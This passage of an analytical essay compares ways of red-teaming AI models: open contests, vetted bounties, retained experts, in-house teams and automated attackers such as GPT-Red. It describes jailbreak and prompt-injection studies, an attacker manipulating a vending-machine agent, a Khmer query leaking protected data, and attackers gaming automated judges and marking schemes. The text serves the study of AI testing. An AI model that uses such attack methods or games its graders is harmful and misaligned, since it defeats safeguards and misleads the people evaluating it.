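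Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a late launch. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another team found it could interrupt the sensors behind an AI weather system, and furious managers ordered the team to stop.

The testers were also often junior and outnumbered. On one government project, six of them faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. Another team consisted of four part-time interns.

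Ren and colleagues call doing just enough to satisfy a regulator "organizational mediocracy." One outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant firm, because regulators were then unlikely to single it out.

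Familiarity with a model helps a team find complex flaws, but it can also make testers less inventive, which is the most awkward finding for supporters of standing teams. One researcher explained that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults suggested by that training, and so run into defences the developers have already built.

Shared habits matter a lot in a small group because they lead testers to miss the same flaws. If five testers each have an even chance of noticing a flaw, and they think independently, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If they think exactly alike, they will all miss it half the time, and adding five more testers who think the same way won't help. Adding one independent tester would cut the chance of missing the flaw to 25%.

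Poor working conditions also weaken the argument that a standing team remembers what it learned from earlier releases, because a team can't remember much if its members are interns or leave after a few months. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support, and at one company managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

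Ren and colleagues recruited partly through their participants' own contacts, and 17 interviews in one country can't show how common these problems are. They also didn't compare managed teams with open programmes. But the pressure to launch isn't unique to China, since experts told Ofcom about firms skipping fixes. The study is good evidence that a standing team can fail in these ways even when its members know how to attack a model.

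### What outside experts can and can't solve

Retaining outside experts is most useful for filling gaps in the staff's knowledge. In its response to NIST, OpenAI argued that no single organisation can easily hire world-class specialists in every subject relevant to AI safety. OpenAI (2025) describes its Red Teaming Network as including individual specialists, research institutions and civil society groups. Newcomers from different fields should also share fewer of the staff's habits, though a company that keeps inviting the same people will lose some of that benefit.

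Outside testers depend less on the developer than employees do, but they may still want the next contract. In Ren and colleagues' study, the tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win and the one whose team had to stop attacking the weather system both worked for outside firms, so hiring contractors had only shifted the pressure onto them.

Contract terms can reduce assessors' incentive to please the company that pays them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says payment never depends on the results, and some assessors decline payment altogether. But assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their work before publication. The company says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy. Even if it uses this power fairly, readers can't tell whether a criticism was left out because it was inaccurate, confidential or unwelcome.

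Government testers are in a firmer position because they don't work only for the developer. UK AISI aims to inform governments about AI's risks as well as to help companies strengthen their systems. But its agreement with OpenAI is voluntary, so it still relies on the company for the deep access that makes its work effective.

None of this obliges a developer to act on the advice it receives. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it took the useful step of asking outside assessors to review its tests of how dangerous a malicious user could make the models. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A company that does this can still reject good advice, but it has to explain its decision publicly.

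The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026, is meant to give internal warnings more weight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the underlying problem as developers being the main assessors of the models they create. Under the accord, each company should have an internal team to check its safeguards and an outside auditor to assess them. Both report to an independent board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

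CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and aim to have the board committees meet by the end of January. A product manager would find it harder to silence a tester who can report to the board. But the accord is voluntary and sets no common testing method, and each company hires its own auditor, which may want to be hired again.

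## The case for combining them, and what automated attackers change

Large developers usually use both a crowd and a standing team. OpenAI runs a public bounty and a private one, retains outside experts and employs its own testers. The usual argument for combining them is that a crowd gives some idea of how many ways a system fails when many people try it, while a standing team can find out how bad one of those failures could get. If so, the order matters, because the organiser can use the results of one exercise to decide what the next should focus on.

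One way to combine experts and a crowd is to have the experts map the risks first and the crowd then search for failures within them. The second Gray Swan contest, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, worked this way. Gray Swan designed 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. For each one, the designers fixed the user's task, the place where an attacker could insert text, the harmful action to provoke and the criteria for success. Contestants could therefore find failures only in situations the designers had already imagined.

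In the reverse order, specialists build on what the crowd finds. In the museum's case, visitors would report the weakness at riddle 17, and the puzzle designer would then work out whether some version of it opened the other thirty-nine. There is some evidence that this works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Amateurs could have supplied every technique, but any single technique might have looked minor to the person doing triage.

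One drawback of starting with the crowd is that a stranger may be the first to know about a serious lead. Companies that want outsiders to test their models for biological weapons risks have therefore tried a third design, in which a vetted crowd works in secret on one dangerous subject.

### A vetted crowd and one dangerous subject

OpenAI opened applications for a biology bounty on GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the company would invite trusted biology red-teamers from a vetted list and consider other applicants. Participants looked for a single prompt that would make the model answer all of OpenAI's five biosafety questions from an empty chat without triggering moderation. They could attack GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. The first to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller amounts for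 partial success.

A non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, reply, finding and message. In July, OpenAI made the programme continuous, doubled the reward and set the 27th as the last day for testing GPT-5.5. After that, only GPT-5.6 would be in scope.

The goal had narrowed since the year before. The earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) had ten questions and offered $10,000 to the first team that answered them all with several different prompts. The 2026 terms had no fixed prize for answering with several prompts, so someone who found five separate weaknesses, one for each question, would have had to rely on OpenAI's discretion for any payment.

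This design keeps some strengths of both arrangements. People whom OpenAI would never have thought to hire can apply, the questions stay out of public view, and the company pays a prize only for a result. But the design gives up most of the crowd's size and nearly all of its independence. If OpenAI announced that nobody had won, outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards were strong or the entrants were weak, and by Kaur's reasoning, how strongly the failed attacks count as evidence depends on which it was.

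Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's cyber and AI security agencies broadly welcomed the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties. The dispute is mostly over the bounties' terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work for the research programme MATS and the testing organisation FAR.AI, object that developers grade entries by criteria participants can't see and have a reason to play down successes. The agreements participants sign also leave unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Capable testers may refuse to sign, though the evidence is thin, consisting of one forum user's comment that signing was "a lot to ask".

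Barton-Cooper and Gleave would still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a waiting period, and could tell governments and other affected developers. Eventually, they want an independent clearing house to receive reports and coordinate fixes, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software since 1988. Anthropic already accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 without a non-disclosure agreement, so a more open channel can work for at least one dangerous subject. Biology may justify more secrecy, but their narrower agreement would protect the dangerous details about as well as the current one.

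### How automated attackers compare with people

In all these designs, people write the attacks. An automated attacker is a program, now usually built on a language model, that writes an attack, reads the target's reply and tries again.

In 2025, automated attackers still did worse than the best people. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) held a contest with more than 500 participants and ran an automated search on 29 of the same scenarios. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries for each. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

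Nasr and colleagues warn that such comparisons are hard to make fairly. Contestants ranged from experts to beginners, and some may have resubmitted attacks repeatedly, so the average result makes people look weak. Pooling everyone's results makes them look strong, because if 100 people each have an independent 3% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one will succeed about 95% of the time. The search had only one run at each scenario and would probably have done better with several.

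The contestants as a group needed fewer queries than the search, but the search could still have been quicker or cheaper for each success. People write slowly, and a program can make hundreds of attempts while a contestant is still thinking.

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is a much stronger attacker. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained it from GPT-5.5 by *self-play*, in which an attacker and a group of defending models improve against each other. The attacker earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and a defender earns one for resisting while still finishing its user's task. Once the defenders learn to block an attack, the attacker has to find another.

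To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt scenarios from the second Gray Swan contest, which differed from GPT-Red's training scenarios. The researchers replaced each contestant's attack with a new one written by GPT-Red, using GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). Even ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack and couldn't test it on the target first.

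The size of the gap is hard to interpret because OpenAI's announcement describes the figures as shares of scenarios, while the paper calls its measure an average attack success rate. The two can be very different. If people made 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios and 13 attempts at each succeeded, their average rate would be 13% even though they had broken all ten.

The two sides also worked under different conditions. GPT-Red had practised against OpenAI's earlier models, while contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, and GPT-5.1 joined the contest only for its second wave. Contestants also usually had to hide the attack from the user, which would give GPT-Red an advantage if OpenAI's version dropped that rule. Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 is fairer because both could test attacks on the target. With the same number of tests, GPT-Red succeeded more often, so its training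 worked, regardless of the true success rate for people.

Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. People wrote all the scenarios in this comparison. The test covered only instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, not attempts to extract forbidden information, such as answers to the biology bounty's five questions. GPT-Red has had less training on those attempts, on attacks spread over several turns, and on attacks that use images. Its human opponents were an open crowd, so the result is little evidence of how it would compare with a retained team that has months to work and can see the safeguards' internal scores.

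### Whether machines replace the crowd or the experts

These results could mean that machines will take over the crowd's broad search and leave people to judge what is harmful, though the claim about search needs qualifying. Machines can supply more attacks than a crowd, but those attacks may be much alike. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) noted that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

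Training can make this worse. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a small open model to attack another one and measured how much its attacks on the same goal differed in meaning. After 24 updates, the attacks in three separate runs kept only 61% to 63% of their original spread. Over the same period, the share of first attempts that worked rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Training rewarded the attacker for success but not for variety, so this is roughly what one would expect.

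Rewarding variety has so far been an unreliable remedy. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), training raised an attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on familiar kinds of goal but made its successful attacks slightly less varied. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs and made others collapse.

GPT-Red's developers had the same problem. When they trained an early attacker against one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to look for each one's flaws. Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of the finished model's attacks by inspecting them, without a numerical comparison, so it is hard to say how that variety would compare with a crowd's.

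OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a novel class of attack, its best-publicised discovery. Human contestants also seem to have found much the same idea, though it is unclear who found it first. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest entries into 27 strategies, and one with the same name as OpenAI's attack class appeared in 13,878 entries and had the highest success rate.

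The second half of the reading, that people will still have to judge harm, looks sounder, because an attacker that makes thousands of attempts will find weaknesses in its automated judge as well as in its target. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the automated attacker learned to raise its score in a way that revealed nothing useful about the defence, so the researchers checked all their attacks by hand. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules, where a grading program recorded a violation that a person might dispute.

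A more radical reading is that machines will also take over the in-depth testing that experts do. GPT-Red's results give this some support. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept advancing. GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

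The evidence is weaker for failures that only a specialist can recognise. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then resisted every genuine attack from the contest when researchers replayed them. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Forbidden requests of this kind are among the areas where GPT-Red had trained least. More training might close that gap, but the published comparison gives no reason yet to stop using experts. It better supports ending payments to a crowd for attacks that a program can both write and check.

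This suggests a different sequence, in which an organiser runs an automated attacker first, fixes what it finds, and then pays people to search for what it missed. OpenAI says it will keep using its own human testers and third parties alongside GPT-Red. But it keeps GPT-Red inside the company so that criminals can't use it, which also stops outsiders from using it to check the company's claims. An automated attacker can therefore replace a crowd's labour more easily than its independence.

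### What each arrangement spends money on

The costs are prizes and judging for open programmes, people's time for standing teams, and computing for automated attackers. Published figures cover only parts of these costs.

| Arrangement | Main expenses | Published figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open contest | Prizes, scenario design, judging | Prize pools of $40,000 and $171,800 in the two Gray Swan contests | Staff, model use, appeals |
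| Vetted bounty | Prizes, vetting, grading | $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak | Staff; no full prize is due if nobody succeeds |
| Retained experts | Fees, recruitment, briefing | About $100 an hour for GPT-4 | Recruitment and analysis |
| In-house team | Salaries | 143 person-days in Ofcom's hypothetical first test | Fixes |
| Automated attacker | Computing, engineers, checking | For GPT-Red, about as much computing as a recent GPT-5 model's reinforcement learning | A price in dollars |

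The difference in cost between experts and crowds may be smaller than their reputations suggest. At the reported rate, OpenAI's GPT-4 testers would have earned between $50,000 and $200,000 in total, depending on their hours, which is about the range of the two prize pools. Smaller contests can cost less. Nasr and colleagues offered $14,600 to the seven top scorers, plus $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Ofcom's estimate suggests that the larger expense may be the staff who plan the tests and deal with the results.

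Training the automated attacker GPT-Red was expensive, but the company can reuse it on each new model, whereas a contest needs new prizes every time. A related task gives a hint of the running costs. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 could solve a reverse-engineering challenge in about ten minutes for $1.73, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. At $100 an hour, the expert would cost $1,200, nearly 700 times as much. However, one challenge that the model happened to solve is a poor guide to the average cost, and the $1.73 excludes the labour of setting up the task and checking the answer.

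OpenAI, at least, is still spending more on people. It raised its security rewards less than four months after announcing GPT-Red and planned an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers, as Ticong reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (2026).

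## Which arrangement finds a wider range of failures

Supporters of open testing expect a crowd to find more kinds of failure than a small team. This is hard to check because coverage is the share of all possible kinds of failure that testers find, and nobody knows the total. Researchers can estimate coverage by matching failures to a list of harms, grouping transcripts with similar content, or comparing the results of two separate searches.

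### Lists and clusters

When researchers count how many listed harm categories testers have reached, a category with one finding counts the same as a category with 500, so some also measure how evenly the findings are spread across the categories. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for AI agents, uses the *Gini-Simpson index*, the probability that two random findings belong to different categories.

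The index is one minus the sum of the squares of each category's share of the findings. If the museum's visitors made 100 findings, ten in each of ten categories, the index would be 0.90. If 91 findings fell in one category and the other nine categories had one each, it would be only 0.17, although the visitors had reached the same ten categories. *ASPIRE* calculates separate scores for the harm, the method of attack and the place where the attacker inserted text. Testers who caused ten kinds of harm with one method of attack would score well for harms and badly for methods.

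If a list of failure categories has a gap, later tests based on it can have the same gap. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who work with red-teaming datasets, reports that those who adapted existing data worked within the original creators' assumptions and categories.

Grouping transcripts by meaning doesn't require a list of subjects. A model turns each transcript into a series of numbers called an *embedding*, so that transcripts about similar things get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups transcripts with similar embeddings into clusters, and people read some from each cluster to name it. This can reveal a subject that nobody had listed.

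More clusters don't always mean wider coverage. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares two settings of an automated attacker. The more aggressive setting produced more successful attacks, which the algorithm sorted into 24 clusters, compared with 14 for the other setting. The two sets of attacks covered a comparable range of harms. With more attacks to sort, the algorithm had mostly divided the same subjects more finely.

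### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate the number of animals in a wood by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and later catching some more. If 40% of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about 40% of the population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains this method, called capture-recapture, and notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software.

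Suppose a crowd finds 40 distinct failures in the museum's chatbot and a hired team finds 25, with 10 found by both. The crowd found 10 of the team's 25 failures, or 40%. If the crowd also found 40% of all failures, the total is 40 × 25 / 10 = 100. The two groups together found 55 (40 + 25 − 10), so about 45 would remain undiscovered.

This calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that every failure is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a chatbot. The table shows what would happen if the chatbot really had 100 failures and each group found the same number as before, but the groups had more or fewer failures in common.

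| How the groups searched | Shared failures | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 100 | 45 | 45 |
| Both found the same easy failures | 20 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Each specialised | 2 | 500 | 437 | 37 |

When both groups find the easy failures, the organiser may stop testing with more than half of the failures undiscovered. This could easily happen with two crowds competing for the same kind of prize. A crowd and a team of virologists are more likely to have too few findings in common, which would make the chatbot look far worse than it is.

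Splitting the failures by difficulty can reduce the error. In the case with 20 shared failures, suppose 19 took a single message to trigger and one took a long conversation. If the crowd found 24 quick failures and the team found 20, the estimate for quick failures is about 25. If the crowd found 16 slow failures and the team found 5, the estimate for slow failures is 80. The combined estimate of 105 is close to the true total, but it depends heavily on the single slow match. If staff decided that one more of the team's slow failures matched one of the crowd's, the estimate of 80 would fall to 40.

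Staff therefore need a clear rule for when two reports describe the same failure. They also need to record who found each one, because the method requires the number of faults that each person found alone and the number that both found, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains for two inspectors.

An organiser who has run only one search can use the statistician Anne Chao's 1984 formula to estimate how many failures it missed. The formula compares the number of failures reported exactly once with the number reported exactly twice. If 20 of the 40 failures the crowd found had one report each and 8 had two, the formula estimates that at least 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 failures remain unseen. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses this approach for a different problem, notes that the estimate tends to be too low and covers only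 what the same sampling process could reach. The museum could therefore estimate how many more failures similar visitors would find, but not how many a puzzle designer would find.

### What Anthropic's crowdworkers found and missed

The best-known red-teaming datasets can show which subjects people chose to test. But they come from attacks on different models, so comparing their overlap wouldn't show which group of testers searched more widely.

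*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) analyses the 38,961 attacks by Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers. The workers saw a short list of example topics. They attacked twelve models, one for each combination of three sizes and four approaches to safety. Before each attack they wrote down their plan, and after each message they picked the more harmful of two replies.

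About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging about 620 each, compared with about 28 for each of the others. Some workers reused a template, changing only a word or two each time. Most were paid for each set of five conversations they completed, so reusing a template was a sensible way to earn more.

Kaur gives a standard correction for results that resemble one another. It divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Even if ρ were only 0.01 for attacks by the same person, the most active workers' 31,000 attacks would estimate a success rate only as precisely as about 4,300 independent ones.

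Reviewers who re-rated 1,000 of the attacks also tagged each with up to two of 20 subjects. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying. Grouping all the attacks by meaning revealed less obvious subjects, including animal abuse and subtle attempts to obtain misinformation. The tag "Other" was also common, which Ganguli and colleagues took as a sign that any fixed list would probably be incomplete.

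The crowd still left large gaps. The models were trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks on their coding ability. A few of Anthropic's own staff also found a class of attack, which they called roleplay attacks, that was missing from the 324 crowdworkers' data. But the staff tested informally, so the study can't show how many of the crowd's discoveries they would have missed.

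Ganguli and colleagues thought more domain experts, or instructions that mentioned coding, might have produced the missing attacks. They had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity, and were unsure how much guidance to give. They suggested combining free exploration with a list of attack types for testers to work through.

### An open event with set topics

The public event at DEF CON in August 2023 came close to this combination because any attendee could take part but the organisers set the challenges. In the White House account *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) described it as the first public event of its kind. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies whose models were tested.

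Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight models in more than 17,000 conversations, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The conversations covered 21 topics, including cybersecurity, misinformation and human rights.

Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging, or about one for every six conversations. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions on faulty maths, 61% on false geography, 45% on false legal information and 20% of those that tried to get a model to excuse human rights violations. These figures overstate how often attacks worked, since contestants had less reason to submit conversations they thought had failed.

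Because the topics varied, the crowd tested for everyday mistakes as well as offensive behaviour. But contestants still repeated themselves, trying one well-known trick 580 times without success.

The data also limit what anyone can learn about a particular model, because the organisers didn't label the conversations by company. Some companies provided research models with little safety training, while others added extra layers of protection. A failure in the data may therefore have affected one model or all eight.

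CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the next year's event as less flashy and more procedural than the first, with less emphasis on one-off prompts. Participants tested a single model, OLMo, and could report any unexpected behaviour outside its documented purpose and scope. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people prepared 200 reports and the organisers paid out $7,400. Participants could therefore report problems that nobody had listed, but they produced far fewer reports per person than the 2023 contestants had submitted attempts.

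### STAR's generated instructions

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tested a more controlled approach at Google DeepMind. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models, averaging about 16 turns each. A program wrote separate instructions for every conversation by filling in a template with up to five *parameters*, or settings:

- the safety rule that the tester should try to make the model break
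- how aggressively to try, from low to high
- the kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the tester chose
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target.

A similar program at the museum might tell one tester to pretend to be a grandparent and ask politely for the answer to riddle 17, and tell the next to demand the answer to riddle 30. Because the program chooses combinations at random, the organiser can spread testing evenly and later see which combinations lead to failures. In STAR, neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to how often the model produced stereotypes, but it was more likely to produce them about women of colour than about white men. Testers choosing their own subjects might never have produced enough examples to reveal this.

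To compare approaches, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: STAR, the Anthropic study, the DEF CON event, and real conversations from 2023 that users of another model had flagged as undesirable. They grouped the conversations by meaning into 20 clusters. Two reviewers independently named each cluster, and a third helped settle disagreements. From the published counts, readers can calculate how concentrated each source's conversations were in a few clusters.

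| Source | Three largest clusters | Share in those three | Chance that two conversations fall in different clusters | Clusters with under 1% of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic study | Help with malicious acts; creative writing and sexual content; crime | 52.4% | 88% | 6 |
| DEF CON event | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; account security | 42.5% | 90% | 4 |
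| STAR | Gender and race bias; racism; medicine | 55.9% | 86% | 7 |
| Flagged real use | Advice; images and software; refusals and AI training | 54.6% | 86% | 3 |

If the conversations had been spread evenly across the clusters, the three largest clusters would have held 15% of them, and two conversations chosen at random would have fallen in different clusters 95% of the time.

Open-ended instructions didn't give broader coverage. Anthropic's workers could choose almost any subject, but more than half of their conversations fell in three clusters. STAR's conversations were about as concentrated, mostly because its instructions directed testers towards bias and stereotypes. Weidinger and colleagues argue that STAR gave them more control over what people tested without making the conversations more repetitive, which seems fair. They describe the coverage as "similar" in the caption to their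 map of the clusters, which fits the counts better than the "improved coverage" they claim in the abstract.

The DEF CON conversations were the most varied of the three red-teaming sources on every measure in the table. This is only weak evidence for combining open entry with a wide range of set topics, because the event also had different models and testers from the others, and because the clusters include failed attacks. DEF CON's largest cluster contained many refusals, and Anthropic's workers thought only about 35% of their own attacks had succeeded. The table therefore shows the range of attacks people tried, which may differ from the range of failures they found.

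### Failures in ordinary use

None of the three red-teaming exercises covered all the problems that real users flagged. A cluster of conversations about advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations, and a cluster about images and software made up another 13%. Only 100 of the 11,626 red-teaming conversations compared fell in either cluster, so combining all three exercises would have done little to fill the gap.

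Another way to measure the match is to add up the smaller of the two sources' shares in each cluster. Two sources with identical shares would score 100%. When matched against the flagged conversations, DEF CON scores 45%, STAR 31% and the Anthropic study 30%. But about 11 points of DEF CON's score come from the cluster on refusals and AI training, so its advantage in finding harmful failures may be smaller.

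A mismatch between what users flag and what red-teamers find doesn't necessarily mean that red-teamers missed something dangerous. A user might flag a bad restaurant recommendation, while a red-teamer is right to spend more time on bombs. The mismatch is more worrying if the developer wants to know how the product will fail for ordinary customers.

Weidinger and colleagues give several reasons for caution about their comparison. They used existing datasets instead of giving similar testers different instructions under the same conditions. Differences in the models' writing styles may have affected the clusters, and the method for mapping the conversations assumes a more even spread of data than red-teaming is likely to produce. Their testers also couldn't upload documents, while real users may have been able to, and this could explain some of the gap in the cluster on images and software.

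STAR's approach also has drawbacks. The researchers thought testers could handle only about five parameters, and specialists might find such detailed instructions restrictive. Weidinger and colleagues suggest letting experts treat the instructions as a starting point. The method also still depends on finding suitable testers. The researchers assigned some attacks to members of the targeted group, but they couldn't recruit enough people from some groups.

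More recent research also finds a gap between adversarial tests and ordinary use. Kaur compared two standard sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts had a similarity score of about 0.18 with each other but less than 0.06 with the real queries. Kaur notes that the queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble what real attackers send. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knew of none.

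### What newer studies add

The closest recent test of instructions is an experiment by Feffer and colleagues, who used an AI attacker. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples, and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). The same patterns appeared when the researchers used a stronger AI model as the attacker.

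These differences may have other causes, because the five original sets of instructions differed in more than their examples and definitions. The experiment also measured success rather than variety. Examples could raise the success rate by encouraging attackers to copy them, which would reduce the range of failures found. An organiser who judged instructions only by their success rate might therefore choose those with the narrowest coverage.

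More attempts also do less to widen the range of failures found when organisers set the targets in advance. Contestants in Gray Swan's spring contest made an average of about 41,000 attempts at each harmful behaviour, based on figures from Gray Swan (2025), but they had little reason to look for other behaviours.

Besides instructions, coverage depends on the make-up of the team, the number of rounds of attack and the tools available to the model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The make-up of the team matters partly because of language. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes an event at which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected information from simulated applications. One application held out for 1.09 hours against a participant working in English, who tried 58 techniques. When asked a simple question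 in Khmer, it revealed the information immediately.

That comparison shows how a large test could miss an easy failure, but it involves only one participant and one application, so it can't show how much weaker AI systems usually are in Khmer. STAR tested only in English, and all its participants lived in the United States, as did Anthropic's crowdworkers. Adding another thousand English speakers to either study would probably have widened coverage less than adding a few Khmer speakers. A managed team could recruit those speakers deliberately, while an open programme would have to attract them.

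None of these studies gave an open crowd and a managed team the same model, amount of time and definition of a distinct failure, so they can't show which arrangement finds more kinds of failure overall. The evidence is stronger for varying the testers and their assignments, which either arrangement can do.

Red-teaming alone may still miss problems that arise in normal use. In a pilot for NIST, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues used model testing, red-teaming and field testing to evaluate seven applications in everyday scenarios, such as planning meals and discussing television without spoilers. NIST (2025) concluded that all three methods could supply both expert judgements and the testers' own impressions, which evaluators could then combine. The pilot showed that combining them was workable but did not establish how many extra failures this would find.

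Organisers can also check their findings against failures that have already happened. *RealHarm* (2025) is a collection of harmful AI conversations from an incident database, social media and major news sites. If the museum's testers had never tried anything like one of those incidents, the staff would know what to test next. The collection includes only incidents for which someone published a substantial part of the conversation, so it would miss a child who received a wrong answer and went home without mentioning it.

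## Which arrangement finds the hardest failures

The search for a universal jailbreak is the clearest test of depth, because such a jailbreak is both hard to find and dangerous. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps, and a jailbreak that works on only some of them may leave them stuck. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a good answer to each of ten steps would get good answers to all ten only about 0.6% of the time. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a similar calculation to argue that blocking universal jailbreaks would greatly reduce the help an amateur could get.

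Their paper is about the filters Anthropic later used in its bounties. These are separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's replies, and can stop a reply partway through. Anthropic tested them first with an invited crowd, then with the public, and later with a continuing bounty.

### The invited bounty

Anthropic ran the first test through HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Those invited included professors, contract red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and triggered the filters at least three times.

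Participants received a description of how the filters worked and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

To grade the answers, the researchers first put the questions to a model without safeguards. A program turned the model's replies into a marking scheme for each question, listing the information a useful answer would contain. Another program then counted how much of that information appeared in each participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average that the model without safeguards achieved on that question. For most of the programme, participants could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

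None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six with all their reports combined. More than 30 reports passed on the easiest question, but only four passed on the hardest.

Anthropic describes this as over 3,000 hours of testing, a cautious figure. The researchers' best estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. That estimate may be too high because they calibrated it using participants' own reports of their hours.

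The filters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't reasonably have released filters this strict. One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let users see up to 128 more *tokens* (words or pieces of words) after a filter had flagged a reply. They fairly didn't count it as a failure of the filters, but a real attacker could have used it.

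The grading probably made the participants look more successful than they were. The best reports mostly exploited the marking scheme, for example with very long answers that collected points through volume. Participants also changed the questions to get them past the filters, which often removed the harmful part. When the researchers replayed a sample of the attempts on the unrestricted model, only about 16% produced an answer that passed.

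### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the filters. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. The number of people who passed the first level was also 339, so the participant count seems to leave out everyone who failed it.

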